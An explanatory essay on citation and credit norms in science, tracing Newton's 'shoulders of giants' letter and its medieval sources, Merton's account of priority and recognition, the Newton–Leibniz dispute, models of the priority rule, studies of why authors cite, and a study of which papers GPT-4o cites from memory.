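# Citation and Credit Norms in Science, and Whether They Apply to Training AI on Published Work

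## The "shoulders of giants" saying and the basic terms

Scientists expect one another to cite the earlier work they build on, and their main reward for publishing a result is recognition from other researchers that it is theirs. These expectations, called citation and credit norms, developed among people who wrote papers for each other to read. AI companies now use the same papers to train language models (programs that learn to predict text), and people disagree about whether the norms apply to that use.

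The best-known sentence about scientific debt comes from a letter Isaac Newton wrote to Robert Hooke, an older colleague at the Royal Society of London: "If I have seen further it is by standing on the shoulders of Giants." The Historical Society of Pennsylvania owns the letter and has put it online as *Isaac Newton letter to Robert Hooke, 1675*. Newton dated it 5 February 1675, which is 15 February 1676 in the modern calendar. The English year then began on 25 March, and England's calendar ran ten days behind the one used across most of the Continent.

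Newton and Hooke had been at odds over light since 1672, when Newton sent the Royal Society a paper on colours. Hooke's *Considerations upon Mr. Newton's discourse on light and colours* accepted the observations but could not see "any undeniable argument" for the hypothesis that Newton drew from them. Newton told Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, that he was glad so acute an objector had said nothing to weaken it. According to the Edward Worth Library's *Newton and Hooke*, both men still resented the dispute three years later. In December 1675 Newton sent Oldenburg a second paper, a "Hypothesis" about light. The Society began to hear it on 9 December, and Hooke protested that everything in it was already in his book *Micrographia* (1665). He must have protested before 10 January, when Newton answered him in a letter to Oldenburg that the Newton Project has transcribed, although William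 Ashworth, in the Linda Hall Library's *Isaac Newton* (2026), dates the protest to 20 January.

In that January letter, Newton considered Hooke's claim part by part. He credited Hooke with the idea that light consists of vibrations in the ether, a fine medium that natural philosophers supposed to fill space. He put the idea that the ether can vibrate among the "old notions", free for anyone to use. He challenged Hooke to show that any of the rest came from *Micrographia*, and to say which parts of that book were Hooke's own, since Newton thought Hooke had taken the reduction of all colours to two from Descartes. He expected Hooke to claim the explanation of the colours of thin plates (transparent films, such as a soap bubble's skin) and denied in advance that he had taken it from Hooke. Newton did know the book, which the encyclopedia article *Newton, Isaac* lists among the works he read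 and annotated.

Hooke then wrote to Newton directly, deploring public controversy and proposing that they correspond in private. In his famous reply of 5 February, Newton accepted the offer and gave credit more generously than he had in January. He wrote that Descartes had taken "a good step" and that Hooke had added much, especially by "taking the colours of thin plates into philosophical consideration". The next sentence is the one about standing on the shoulders of giants. Newton had not strictly contradicted himself, because raising a subject is a different contribution from explaining it. It is less clear whether he meant the compliment. Ashworth is sure he did not, and adds that Hooke never acknowledged receiving the letter. According to the University of Seville's *On the shoulders of giants*, the historian Frank Manuel suspected a jibe at Hooke, who was short and somewhat hunchbacked.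 The evidence for that is thin, because the image was already well worn and follows naturally after Newton names two predecessors.

### Where the saying came from

Newton named no source for the saying, and probably nobody expected him to. English readers could find versions in the 1624 edition of Robert Burton's *The Anatomy of Melancholy* and in George Herbert's collection of proverbs, but later generations thought Newton had invented the line.

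John of Salisbury, an English scholar and later bishop of Chartres, recorded an older form of the saying in his *Metalogicon* (1159), a defence of logic and the arts of language. He wrote that Bernard of Chartres used to compare his contemporaries to dwarfs perched on the shoulders of giants. Bernard said his contemporaries saw more and farther than the ancients because the giants lifted them up, not because they were taller or had sharper sight. Bernard was chancellor of the cathedral school at Chartres from about 1119 and died in 1124. Mañas Núñez (2020), in *Memoria, Eloquentia and Sapientia in John of Salisbury's Metalogicon*, prints the Latin text and calls Bernard one of John's teachers. This cannot be right, because by John's own account he first went to France to study in 1136, the year after Henry I of England died.

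Jeauneau (2009), in *Rethinking the School of Chartres*, gives a better account of the saying's origin. The earliest written version is by William of Conches, a pupil of Bernard's who later taught John for three years, and John most likely got the saying from him. William used it in his notes on Priscian, a Latin grammarian of about the year 500, to explain Priscian's remark that the younger grammarians are the more perceptive. In the first draft of the notes, William reasons that the ancients had only the books they wrote themselves, whereas his own generation has all of those and everything written since. In the revised draft he is more modest, saying that the moderns are better placed than the ancients but not more learned, and that they owe most of what they see to the ancients' merit. William does not name Bernard in either passage as Jeauneau quotes them, and John names Bernard but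 not William, so if Jeauneau is right, neither man fully credited his sources for a saying about intellectual debt.

People who use the image admit a debt and claim progress, and readers have disagreed about which matters more. Chevalier (2025), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, reports the novelist and medievalist Umberto Eco's view that it can express either humility (we depend entirely on the past) or quiet pride (we do see further). The historian Jacques Le Goff asked whether this was really the fullest idea of progress that the Middle Ages could form. William's first draft suggests a fairly definite idea of progress, in which knowledge grows because books accumulate, with no need for greater talent. The Spanish humanist Juan Luis Vives rejected the comparison in 1531. He wrote that ancients and moderns are all of the same stature, and that earlier writers lift later ones only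 if the later ones are equally studious and equally fond of the truth.

The image credits giants in general but names none of them. Robert K. Merton, the American sociologist whose papers from 1938 onwards did much to found the sociology of science, wrote a book about the missing names. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (1965) is a rambling letter to a fellow historian that traces the saying back through the centuries. Part of the joke, as Ashworth describes it, is that an odd citation passes unchanged from author to author, a good sign that nobody has looked at the source. The saying's own history includes an example. Burton had credited it to "Didacus Stella, in luc 10", meaning Diego de Estella's commentary on chapter 10 of Luke's Gospel. Later editors took "luc" for the Roman poet Lucan and directed readers to a passage of his *Pharsalia* that doesn't mention a dwarf.

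### How references became regular

Burton's note was precise for its time. Most writers before the twentieth century pointed to their sources when and how they pleased, as Lusinchi (2026) shows in *Chapter and Verse*, a history of the practice. Montaigne filled his *Essays* with quotations in the late sixteenth century but rarely told the reader where to find them. He quotes Cicero as saying that to philosophise is to prepare for death, but does not say that the line is in the *Tusculan Disputations* or that Cicero took it from Plato's *Phaedo*. Some references were more exact. The Geneva Bible of 1560 had precise cross-references in its margins, and the playwright Ben Jonson gave editions, volumes and pages.

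Learned journals began in 1665, with the *Journal des sçavans* in Paris and the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, which Oldenburg edited. Because a journal article has a date, a volume and a page, later authors could cite it exactly, but they were slow to do so. Around 1818 the mathematician Laplace sometimes named the journal and volume in which Lagrange had proved something, but more often he gave less detail.

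Historians began citing their sources sooner, but at first they had no settled expectation about how much to cite. Edward Gibbon's footnotes to *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* give author, title, volume, place of publication and page. At about the same time, David Hume began to identify his sources only after he was reprimanded for leaving them out of his *History of England*. A few decades earlier, the French cleric Jean-Baptiste Thiers had complained that a rival's over-meticulous citations did nothing but fatten the book.

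Citation rules settled late. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity contains no references. Merton himself, in a 1938 article, cited an address that the economist Josiah Stamp had given in Aberdeen on 6 September 1934. Lusinchi could not find it in the printed proceedings and eventually traced it to a report in *The New York Times*. In the same article Merton quoted a well-known proposition of the sociologist W. I. Thomas without saying where Thomas had published it. The journal's editors accepted this, and other writers at the time cited sources in the same way. As late as 1965 the sociologist Norman Kaplan searched for explicit guides to citation and found few. *The Chicago Manual of Style* began in 1906 as a handbook for printers and had become one for authors and editors by the early 1980s. Journals now prescribe the form of every entry, and word processors and reference managers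 have the styles built in. Lusinchi suggests several causes, among them the growth in the number of researchers and journals, public cases of fraud and the move to digital publishing, but offers them only as musings, since nobody has yet studied the change properly.

### Citation, acknowledgement, credit and priority

A *citation*, or reference, is an explicit pointer in a text to an earlier work that the text draws or comments on. An *acknowledgement* is thanks or recognition that a paper's authors give to people or sources that are neither authors nor cited works, though the verb "to acknowledge" can mean giving credit in any form. *Credit* is other researchers' recognition that a contribution is yours, together with the career benefits that follow. *Priority* is the status of having made a result public first, and Newton later fought Leibniz over priority for the calculus.

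Lusinchi's own article illustrates each of these. Citations appear in brackets throughout the text. For example, a remark about Gibbon's footnotes cites page 39 of a 1998 paper by Robert Connors. The acknowledgements follow the conclusion and thank two anonymous reviewers and two editors, whose help is not published anywhere a reader could look it up. Some notes combine citation and acknowledgement. One cites a book by Ruth Finnegan and adds that she found the example under discussion, which a citation alone would not show. The evidence for priority is the dates on the first page, which show that the article was submitted on 25 February 2025, accepted on 17 September 2025 and published on 19 January 2026. Credit comes later, if at all, when other people cite the work, mention it or hire its author.

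### Norms, laws and habits

A *norm* is a rule that members of a community expect each other to follow and criticise each other for breaking, whether or not it is law. This criticism separates a norm from a habit, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued about social rules in general. If most authors leave out page numbers but nobody minds when someone includes them, leaving them out is only a habit. By this test, Merton's loose references of 1938 broke no norm, because no one at the time thought the worse of him for them, though a copy editor would object to the same references today.

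A law differs from a norm in that courts enforce it, even when the offender's colleagues are indifferent. The 2017 edition of *The Chicago Manual of Style* lists "ethics, copyright laws, and courtesy to readers" as reasons for naming one's sources, but an act can satisfy one of these and violate another. Lusinchi's article has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy it if they credit the author and the original publication. Someone who reposts the text without the author's name breaches the licence, and the copyright holder can sue. Someone who restates the argument in new words without credit breaks no law, because copyright protects wording and not ideas, but other scholars would call the omission plagiarism. Conversely, a website that reprints a whole copyrighted article without permission, but with a full and accurate reference, has met the norm of citation and probably broken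 the law.

### Language models

A *language model* is a program trained to predict text. Its developers give it a passage, have it predict the next word or part of a word, and adjust its internal numbers, called *parameters*, to make the right continuation slightly more probable. They repeat this across an enormous body of writing, the *training data*, which commonly includes scientific papers, books, computer code and web pages. Once trained, the model can write prose, answer questions and produce proofs without consulting those texts again.

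Citation norms took shape around authors, who have read particular works, usually know which ones mattered, and can cite them. The developers of a model have not read most of the papers they train it on, and the model is a very long list of numbers with no obvious place for a footnote. A court's ruling on copyright would not settle what developers owe the papers' authors, since a norm can bind people where the law has no rule. Does a duty made for authors also apply to people who train models on their work?

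## Priority: why being first is rewarded

The duty to give credit is one side of an exchange whose terms Merton described. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) named four norms that he thought scientists share. Universalism means judging a claim by the evidence, whoever makes it. Disinterestedness means not bending results to suit oneself, and organised scepticism means holding back judgement until one has examined the evidence. He called the remaining norm "communism", in quotation marks, meaning that scientists own their findings in common. Bernard Barber, another sociologist, later proposed "communality" as a less loaded word.

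Merton took the purpose of science to be extending certified knowledge. Every finding depends on earlier ones, so he treated findings as the product of collaboration and the property of the whole community. On his account, a discoverer gets no special right to use a finding, restrict it or leave it to heirs, only a claim to "recognition and esteem" roughly in proportion to what the finding adds. Boyle's law, a rule about gases, is named after Robert Boyle, but physicists don't need his family's permission to use it.

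If findings belong to everyone, then a scientist who keeps one secret is withholding other people's property. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, left much of his best work unpublished. The novelist Aldous Huxley admired his genius but thought such a man "selfish and anti-social", and Merton took this criticism as a sign that scientists are expected to share their findings. By contrast, a US court held in an 1897 patent case about the American Bell Telephone Company that an invention is the inventor's absolute property and that the inventor may keep it from the public.

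In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Merton used this account to explain why scientists, many of them otherwise mild, have so often fought over who was first. He thought vanity was a poor explanation, because friends and bystanders with nothing to gain often join in and argue as people do when someone has broken a rule. If recognition for originality is the only thing a discoverer can own, anyone who takes it leaves the discoverer with no claim to the discovery.

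Merton later argued, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), that scientists paradoxically acquire private property in a result only by giving it away. Recognition from peers is the basic reward, and salary, promotion and laboratory space follow from it. People who use a result give that recognition by naming its source, so the exchange would weaken if they stopped, as some now fear will happen when readers get their answers from AI systems.

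This exchange took time to establish. Merton credits Oldenburg, the first editor of the *Philosophical Transactions*, with persuading natural philosophers to give up their habitual secrecy by guaranteeing them honour for what they disclosed. Boyle still worried enough about "philosophical robbery" to leave sealed and dated accounts of his discoveries with the Royal Society, and French scientists did the same at their own academy. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman explains the worry in a 1988 essay, reprinted in Garfield's *Ownership Rights in Science* (1989), by comparing scientists with people selling a house. The seller knows the price before handing over the keys, but scientists have to publish before they know whether anyone will give them credit.

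### Newton against Leibniz

Newton tried to secure his claim to the calculus without publishing it. He explained why in a draft written after July 1717, the Newton Project's *Origin of Commercium Epistolicum*. In 1671 he had planned to publish his theory of colours together with his "method of fluxions", his form of the calculus, but he gave up the plan for the sake of a quiet life when people began to dispute the theory of colours. In October 1676 he wrote a letter meant for the mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz that mentioned the method but hid its foundation in an anagram. The decoded Latin describes finding the rates at which quantities change from an equation relating them, and the reverse. Newton could later use the anagram to prove that he had known this in 1676, but Leibniz could learn nothing useful from it.

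Leibniz published his own calculus in 1684. Some of Newton's rules and notation appeared in 1693, in a volume by the mathematician John Wallis, and Newton published a full treatise in 1704. The following January an anonymous reviewer in the Leipzig journal *Acta Eruditorum* called Leibniz the inventor and wrote that Newton used fluxions in place of Leibniz's "differences". Historians identify the reviewer as Leibniz himself. Newton took the review as a charge of plagiarism, and John Keill, a mathematician on Newton's side, answered it by accusing Leibniz in turn. Leibniz, a Fellow of the Royal Society, then appealed to the Society, whose president was Newton.

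The Society appointed a committee and published the result as *Commercium Epistolicum*, a collection of old letters with a report in Newton's favour, dated 1712. According to History of Information, Newton picked the committee from his supporters and wrote its findings himself. He then reviewed the book anonymously in *An account of the Commercium Epistolicum*. The review fills 52 pages of the *Philosophical Transactions*, according to the page numbers in the catalogue entry for Cambridge University Library's *Latin translation of the "Account of the Commercium Epistolicum"*. But his later draft repeats an assurance to the Society that he was "so far from publishing the Commercium himself" that he had not even produced some old letters in his possession.

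The draft also shows what Newton thought he stood to lose. "Second Inventors have no right", he wrote. Leibniz had conceded that Newton found the method independently, but Newton thought this only softened the charge against him. If Leibniz had invented it first, Newton was claiming another man's property by saying he had found it in 1665 and 1666. The committee accordingly declared that the proper question was who had invented the method first. Newton could therefore grant that Leibniz might have found it independently and still deny him any right to it.

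Newton's rule does not clearly favour Newton. He had the method about nine years before Leibniz, but Leibniz published his about nine years before Newton's notation appeared in print. If priority goes to whoever makes a result public first, it goes to Leibniz. Newton's supporters therefore had to rely on the date of discovery, which only private papers could establish. Newton was president of the Royal Society, and his friends selected the papers.

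The evidence that Leibniz copied is weak. The committee printed a letter of December 1672 in which Newton described his method for finding tangents. The historian Eberhard Knobloch writes that Leibniz saw this letter only in October 1676, a year after his own discoveries. According to Newton's draft, a copy reached Leibniz in July or August 1676, but that would still have been after those discoveries. Leibniz did transcribe parts of another of Newton's manuscripts in 1676, and historians have argued about what he took from it. Most now regard the calculus as a multiple discovery, one that two people made independently.

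Merton's theory fits the quarrel between Newton and Leibniz well. Neither man wanted to stop the other from using the calculus, and neither asked for money. Keill argued for Newton, and the Swiss mathematician Johann Bernoulli argued anonymously for Leibniz. The case also shows a weakness in the exchange, because the reward depends on a fair judgement of who came first, and Newton controlled the institution that gave the judgement.

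### Gifts, investments and famous names

Warren Hagstrom, an American sociologist, compared scientific papers to gifts in *The Scientific Community* (1965). Journals call them "contributions" and do not pay for them. According to Merton's summary in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Hagstrom held that scientists give information to their colleagues and receive recognition in return, and that money and posts serve mainly to reinforce that exchange. Nobody names a price for a gift, and the giver is not supposed to give it for the sake of a return. This helps explain why scientists who care a great deal about credit are often embarrassed to admit it.

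Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar thought the comparison with gifts left out what scientists do with recognition once they have it. Their *Laboratory Life* (1979) drew on the two years Latour spent observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute. They described credit as a kind of capital, closer to *credibility* than to reward. A researcher uses a grant to buy equipment and hire staff, who produce data to support the arguments in papers. If other scientists find the papers reliable, the researcher can win the next grant and repeat the cycle. In this account, being able to continue the cycle matters more than a prize at the end of a career.

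In Hagstrom's account, a missing credit line matters because it is ungrateful, while in Latour and Woolgar's it matters because the researcher loses working capital. That loss is hardest on researchers who have little capital to begin with.

Those researchers also tend to miss out on credit. In 1942 Merton supposed that recognition roughly matches contribution, but by 1968 Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates earlier in the decade had changed his mind. The laureates kept telling her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton named this the *Matthew effect*, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. One laureate recalled a physicist who had an idea but could find nobody to test it. Others later did the experiment and won the Nobel Prize, leaving him,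 in the laureate's words, "a footnote".

Merton trusted this testimony because it came from people who had gained by the effect, but a laureate's memory cannot establish that two pieces of work were equally good. In 1988 he reported a case that came closer to a test. The geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist John Hubby shared the work throughout on two papers and published them back to back in the same journal. Hubby's name came first on the paper that described the method, and Lewontin's on the one that applied it. By 1985 the first had about 310 citations and the second about 525. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to Lewontin's greater fame among the geneticists who read the papers. They may be right, but a paper with results about natural populations might attract more citations than one about a laboratory method, whoever wrote them.

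Merton's 1968 article, which named the Matthew effect, is an odder example. Merton was its only listed author, but in 1973 he admitted that he had drawn so heavily on interviews by Zuckerman, his lesser-known collaborator, that she should have been a joint author.

He also saw some use in the effect. He reported that any one chemist read only about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals, so a familiar name helps readers decide what to look at. The bias toward familiar names denies a junior author credit, but it may also get the paper read.

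### What the rule does for the division of labour

Merton explained why scientists want to be first, and philosophers have since asked whether a rule that rewards only the first is good for knowledge. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) begins with the observation that a community often does better when its members do not all try the same method.

For example, suppose ten researchers face a problem that they can attack by two methods. Method A has a 60 per cent chance of success and method B a 20 per cent chance, however many people use them. (In Kitcher's own models, a method's chances improve as more people take it up.) If all ten choose A, the chance of solving the problem is 60 per cent. If one of them tries B instead, the chance that at least one method works rises to 68 per cent.

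If each researcher backs the better method, all ten will choose A, and each will have a 6 per cent chance of being the one who solves the problem. A researcher who wants credit does better by moving to B. That person wins if B succeeds and A fails, and half of the time when both succeed, a 14 per cent chance in all. A second person who moves shares that chance and gets 7 per cent, slightly more than the 6.75 per cent of each of the eight who stay. A third would get less than 5 per cent, so only two move. The desire for credit spreads the researchers across both methods, which benefits everyone, though none of them intended it.

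Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the rule is so harsh to those who come second, however close they were, because a second discovery of the same thing brings society little extra benefit. A good system of rewards should therefore discourage work that is likely to duplicate someone else's. With the same two methods and a hundred researchers, 75 would choose A, the stronger method, if every successful group had a full prize to share. Under the priority rule, 80 would choose it, because people using the weaker method are more likely to be beaten by the other group. Strevens argues that society should want this shift towards the stronger method where extra workers improve a method's chances.

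### When it pays to share

The priority rule may also tempt researchers to hide unfinished work, since publishing half of a solution helps rivals find the other half. In *Scientific Sharing* (2017), Strevens argued that researchers who care about credit would often do better to keep intermediate results to themselves, but that they would all be willing to sign a social contract under which everyone shares. Remco Heesen replied in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017) that in many cases they need no contract, because the priority rule already gives each of them a reason to share.

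The disagreement depends on how likely a researcher who withholds a partial result is to finish the whole problem first. Suppose a researcher has finished step one of a two-step problem, each step is worth 1 credit, and a rival is equally able. If the researcher publishes now, step one earns 1 credit. Both then start level on step two, so the researcher has an even chance of finishing it first, and the expected total is 1.5. If the researcher says nothing until both steps are done, the result is 2 credits or none. The expected total is then 2*q*, where *q* is the chance of finishing both steps first, so secrecy is worth more only if *q* is greater than 0.75.

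Suppose the rival has not yet solved step one, and the researcher and the rival are always equally likely to make the next breakthrough. To finish first, the rival must make the next two breakthroughs, which happens a quarter of the time. So *q* is exactly 0.75, and even with a full step's lead, the researcher only breaks even by keeping step one secret. Secrecy does worse if the rival publishes step one on finding it. Half the time, the researcher finishes first and collects 2 credits. The other half, the rival takes the credit for step one and the two compete evenly for step two, so the researcher can expect 0.5 credits. The average is 1.25 credits, against 1.5 for publishing at once.

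The answer changes if step one earns no credit. Publishing is then worth only the 0.5 from an even race for step two, while secrecy is worth *q*, which is greater than 0.5 with any head start. Secrecy is therefore better. If step one instead earns *c* credits, publishing is better when *c* is greater than (*q* − 0.5)/(1 − *q*). This threshold is a quarter of a credit with a modest lead (*q* = 0.6) and a full credit at *q* = 0.75.

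Selfish researchers will often publish early in fields that give real credit for partial results, as Heesen says. Where only the finished theorem or the working drug counts, they have a reason to keep quiet, and a norm of sharing has to work against their interests. The example leaves out, among other things, collaboration, the value of criticism from readers and the chance that step one is wrong, all of which would tend to favour showing the work to somebody, though not necessarily to a rival.

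### Counter-norms, wasteful races and withheld data

Ian Mitroff doubted that scientists hold Merton's norms as simply as Merton stated them. He interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks and reported the results in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974). For each norm he found an opposite that the scientists also defended. They practised secrecy, which some thought sensible because it protected their priority and gave them time to check their results. They also valued stubborn commitment to a hypothesis, whereas Merton's norm was scepticism.

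Merton argued that scientists can break a norm and still hold it. In 1914 German, French and British scientists denounced each other's science on national grounds, and Merton pointed out that the insult depended on the norm, because national bias is a disgrace only to people who think science should be free of it. This does not fully answer Mitroff, because the scientists he studied defended what they did. Merton's *The Ambivalence of Scientists* (1963) offers a better reply. It says that scientists work under pairs of conflicting rules, such as that they must make new knowledge available as soon as possible but must not rush into print. Secrecy before publication and openness afterwards can both be norms. Mitroff's evidence does count against the claim that scientists owe each other everything they know as soon as they know it.

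Economists and philosophers have also worried about the waste when several groups race for one prize. In the example with ten researchers, eight people work on method A and seven of them add nothing. The waste is smaller in practice, since more workers usually mean a better or quicker chance of success, and a second group that reaches the same answer gives some assurance that the first was right. But the priority rule does not reward that assurance, and it may make the first answer worse. In Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex's laboratory experiment, *Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game* (2019), people gathered information before guessing at a hidden fact. Players who could lose their reward to a faster rival gathered less information and guessed less accurately. A game with small stakes differs from a career, but the pressure is of the same kind. Merton thought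 that too much emphasis on originality could lead people to fake evidence, or to hoard their own data while freely using other people's.

Surveys confirm that scientists withhold data. For *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (2002), Eric Campbell and colleagues asked American geneticists about requests for data, materials or further information on published work. Of those who had made such requests, 47 per cent had been refused at least once in the previous three years, though only about 10 per cent of all requests were refused. Among those who had refused, 80 per cent mentioned the effort involved, and 53 per cent wanted to protect their own ability to publish. The incentive models predict such refusals, because scientists already have credit for a published paper and get little more for answering requests about it. The refusals are harder to reconcile with the idea that scientists feel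 strongly bound to hold their findings in common.

Commercial sponsorship gives scientists another reason to withhold findings. In the essay Garfield reprinted, Zuckerman cites a 1986 survey of university scientists in fields relevant to biotechnology, 23 per cent of whom had industry support. A quarter of that group, or about 6 per cent of the whole sample, had produced findings they could not publish without the sponsor's consent. She also describes a dispute between university scientists and a company that had invested $10 million in their joint search for the cystic fibrosis gene. The academics believed the company had held back data to protect its rights and had deprived them of credit. The company replied that it had waited because it did not think the data were reliable.

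## What references are for

Scientists get most of their recognition for a published result through references in other people's papers. Besides giving credit, a reference can support a claim, let readers find and check the source, and place a paper in a debate, and it may do one of these well and fail at another.

Suppose a doctor writes, "According to Patel's 2015 article, aspirin lowers the risk of a second heart attack", and gives the article's details at the end of the paper. (Patel is fictional.) If the article reviews other people's trials, it supports the claim and readers can look it up, but Patel gets credit that belongs largely to the people who ran the trials. If Patel did run a trial but the doctor gives the wrong journal and year, Patel gets the credit but readers struggle to find the article. If the trial found no effect, readers can find the article and see that it doesn't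 support the claim. And if five later trials disagreed with Patel's, an accurate reference may still mislead readers about the state of the debate.

### Debts, persuasion and symbols

Researchers have disagreed since at least the 1970s about why authors cite. Norman Kaplan, who found few written guides to citation in 1965, thought that students learned the practice from their professors and from the habits of journals, and that its main function was to reaffirm the norms of science. Nicolaisen's review of theories of citing, *Citation Analysis*, calls this the normative theory. It fits Merton's account of science as an exchange, in which authors credit their sources in return for using their ideas. The information scientist Manfred Kochen gave the strictest version of this ideal, in which a perfect paper would cite every publication to which it owes something.

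The British sociologist Nigel Gilbert offered a different explanation in *Referencing as Persuasion* (1977). A new result is worth little to its author until colleagues accept it, so the author tries to show them that it matters and rests on work they already trust. Gilbert thought authors therefore cite papers they expect their readers to regard as important and correct.

The two views predict different reference lists. A chemist who learned a technique from an obscure doctoral thesis will cite the thesis if chemists cite to credit work they relied on, but may cite a famous textbook that describes the same technique if they cite to persuade. A chemist citing to persuade may also choose different references for a different journal. Many references fit both views, since an author may have relied on a famous paper. Persuasion also depends to some extent on the norm of giving credit, because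 references would impress nobody if readers thought authors chose them at random.

Stéphane Baldi tested the two views against each other in a 1998 study of astronomers who worked on celestial masers, which are natural sources of intense microwaves. He compared the earlier papers each author cited with those the author could have cited but didn't. Subject matter and other features of the papers' content predicted citation, while their writers' standing made little difference. This favours the normative view, but the specialty was so small that most authors probably knew all the relevant papers. A famous name may matter more in fields where readers can't keep up with the literature.

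Henry Small, who worked at the company that published the main citation index, was more interested in what a reference means to the people who use it. In *Cited Documents as Concept Symbols* (1978), he argued that a much-cited paper comes to stand for one idea, almost as a word does. He studied how chemists wrote about the papers they cited most and found that they largely agreed on what each one stood for. For example, biochemists have cited Oliver Lowry's 1951 paper on measuring protein hundreds of thousands of times, nearly always to say that they used his method. If Small is right, citers should agree closely about a famous paper's meaning and ignore most of its contents. They could also pick up the reference from each other, as speakers pick up a word, without reading the paper.

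### What authors do

Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified all 706 references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics, published in the *Physical Review* between 1968 and 1972, to find out how many mattered. They called a reference perfunctory if it mainly acknowledged that someone else had worked in the area and the reader did not need it to follow the article. They found that 41 per cent were perfunctory and 14 per cent were used to dispute the cited work. Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra used a different scheme on 43 physics articles from 1968 and 1969, and counted only 20 per cent as non-essential and 5 per cent as negative. The share evidently depends considerably on the scheme. A perfunctory reference may also be useful, since it shows the reader where the paper stands among others.

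Chubin and Moitra recommended asking authors why they cite. When Terrence Brooks did so in 1985, the 26 researchers he surveyed most often said they cited to persuade, which supports Gilbert. In 1989 Virginia Cano asked engineers similar questions about 42 of their articles, and they judged 26 per cent of their references non-essential. In both surveys only 2 per cent of the references were negative, which is surprisingly few given that researchers are supposed to practise organised scepticism. Nicolaisen objects to all such surveys, arguing that authors are partly unaware of why one source struck them as relevant and another did not.

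*How Status of Research Papers Affects the Way They Are Read and Cited* (2022), a much larger survey by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 randomly chosen references from their own papers. Respondents said that 54 per cent of the cited papers had influenced them little or not at all, which counts against the view that references mostly record debts. But highly cited papers were more likely than others to have had a real influence, so the survey also gives little support to the idea that authors cite famous papers mainly for decoration.

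Authors may have cited some of the papers without reading them. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury used misprints to try to estimate how often this happens. A famous 1973 physics paper by John Kosterlitz and David Thouless had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint, such as a wrong page number. There were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times. People rarely make the same slip independently, so most of the 196 must have been copied from other reference lists.

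Simkin and Roychowdhury's simplest model assumes that a fraction *R* of citers take the details from the original paper and get them wrong with probability *M*. The rest copy an earlier citation, including any misprint in it. In the long run, copied references are wrong as often as those taken from the original, so *N* citations contain about *NM* misprints. Only people who went to the original introduce new misprints, about *NRM* in total, so the share of misprints that are new is about *R*. In their data, 45 of 196 misprints were new, or 23 per cent, and they concluded that only about a fifth of citers had read the paper.

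People can read a paper and still copy its reference from a list, because that is quicker than typing it out. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied to this objection that anyone with the paper in hand had little reason to copy from an unreliable source. That underestimates the convenience of a ready-made entry, particularly now that software can import one with a click. The method therefore estimates how many people took the details from the original, and some of those may have looked only at its first page. A celebrated paper, the kind Small thought people use as a symbol, is also a poor guide to how people treat ordinary ones.

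An earlier study that Nicolaisen describes suggests less copying. E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* (1975) got one word wrong in the title of a 1964 article by the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Robert Broadus examined 148 later papers that cited both works and found that 23 per cent repeated the mistake. That figure is a minimum for the share who copied, since others could have copied from a list that had the title right.

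### How references became a measure

Eugene Garfield, an American information scientist, proposed a citation index for science in 1955. A reference list leads readers only to older work, but a citation index lets them look up an old paper and find the newer ones that cite it. American lawyers already had *Shepard's Citations*, which listed the later cases that had followed or overruled each court decision. Garfield wanted scientists to be able to check in the same way whether anyone had criticised or corrected a paper before relying on it. His company launched the *Science Citation Index* in 1964.

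An index that lists the citations to a paper also makes it easy to count them. Garfield and his colleague Irving Sher used citation counts to choose journals for the index. They also devised the *impact factor*, which is the average number of citations that a journal's articles from the previous two years receive in a given year. If a journal published a total of 200 articles in 2023 and 2024 and they received 600 citations in 2025, its impact factor for 2025 is 3. Universities and funders later used such figures to judge journals and the people who published in them.

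A citation count gives every reference the same weight, whether the author built on the cited paper, mentioned it in passing or refuted it. This hardly matters to someone searching for related work, but it matters a great deal once jobs depend on the count, because a superfluous reference then helps a researcher as much as a deserved one. Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong's *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (2012) surveyed 6,672 researchers in business and the social sciences. About one in five said a journal editor had pressed them to add references to that journal without pointing to any gap in their paper, and 57 per cent said they would add superfluous references before submitting to a journal known to press authors in this way.

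Governments can create the same incentive. After a 2010 reform, Italy began using citation indicators in academic promotion decisions. In *Citation Gaming Induced by Bibliometric Evaluation* (2019), Alberto Baccini and colleagues compared countries by the share of their citations that came from their own researchers. Italy's share rose after the change in a way that comparable countries' shares did not. The comparison can't identify which references were strategic, but the timing is hard to explain without strategic citing.

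### Which papers models choose

Language models now suggest references and often write whole reference lists. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) tested what GPT-4o cites from memory, without search. They gave it the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021, and asked for as many references as each paper actually had, about 275,000 in total.

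About 43 per cent of the model's references matched a real publication. Of those, roughly 90 per cent were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field and year, and over 60 per cent were in the top 1 per cent, more than twice the rate in the human lists. The gap remained when Algaba and colleagues compared the model's references with only the most-cited ones in each human list. They conclude that models strengthen the Matthew effect, by which well-known work attracts still more recognition. Part of the bias may come from memory rather than preference. A famous paper's title appears many times in the training data, so a model can reproduce it. It is more likely to garble an obscure title, and that reference then drops out of the comparison.

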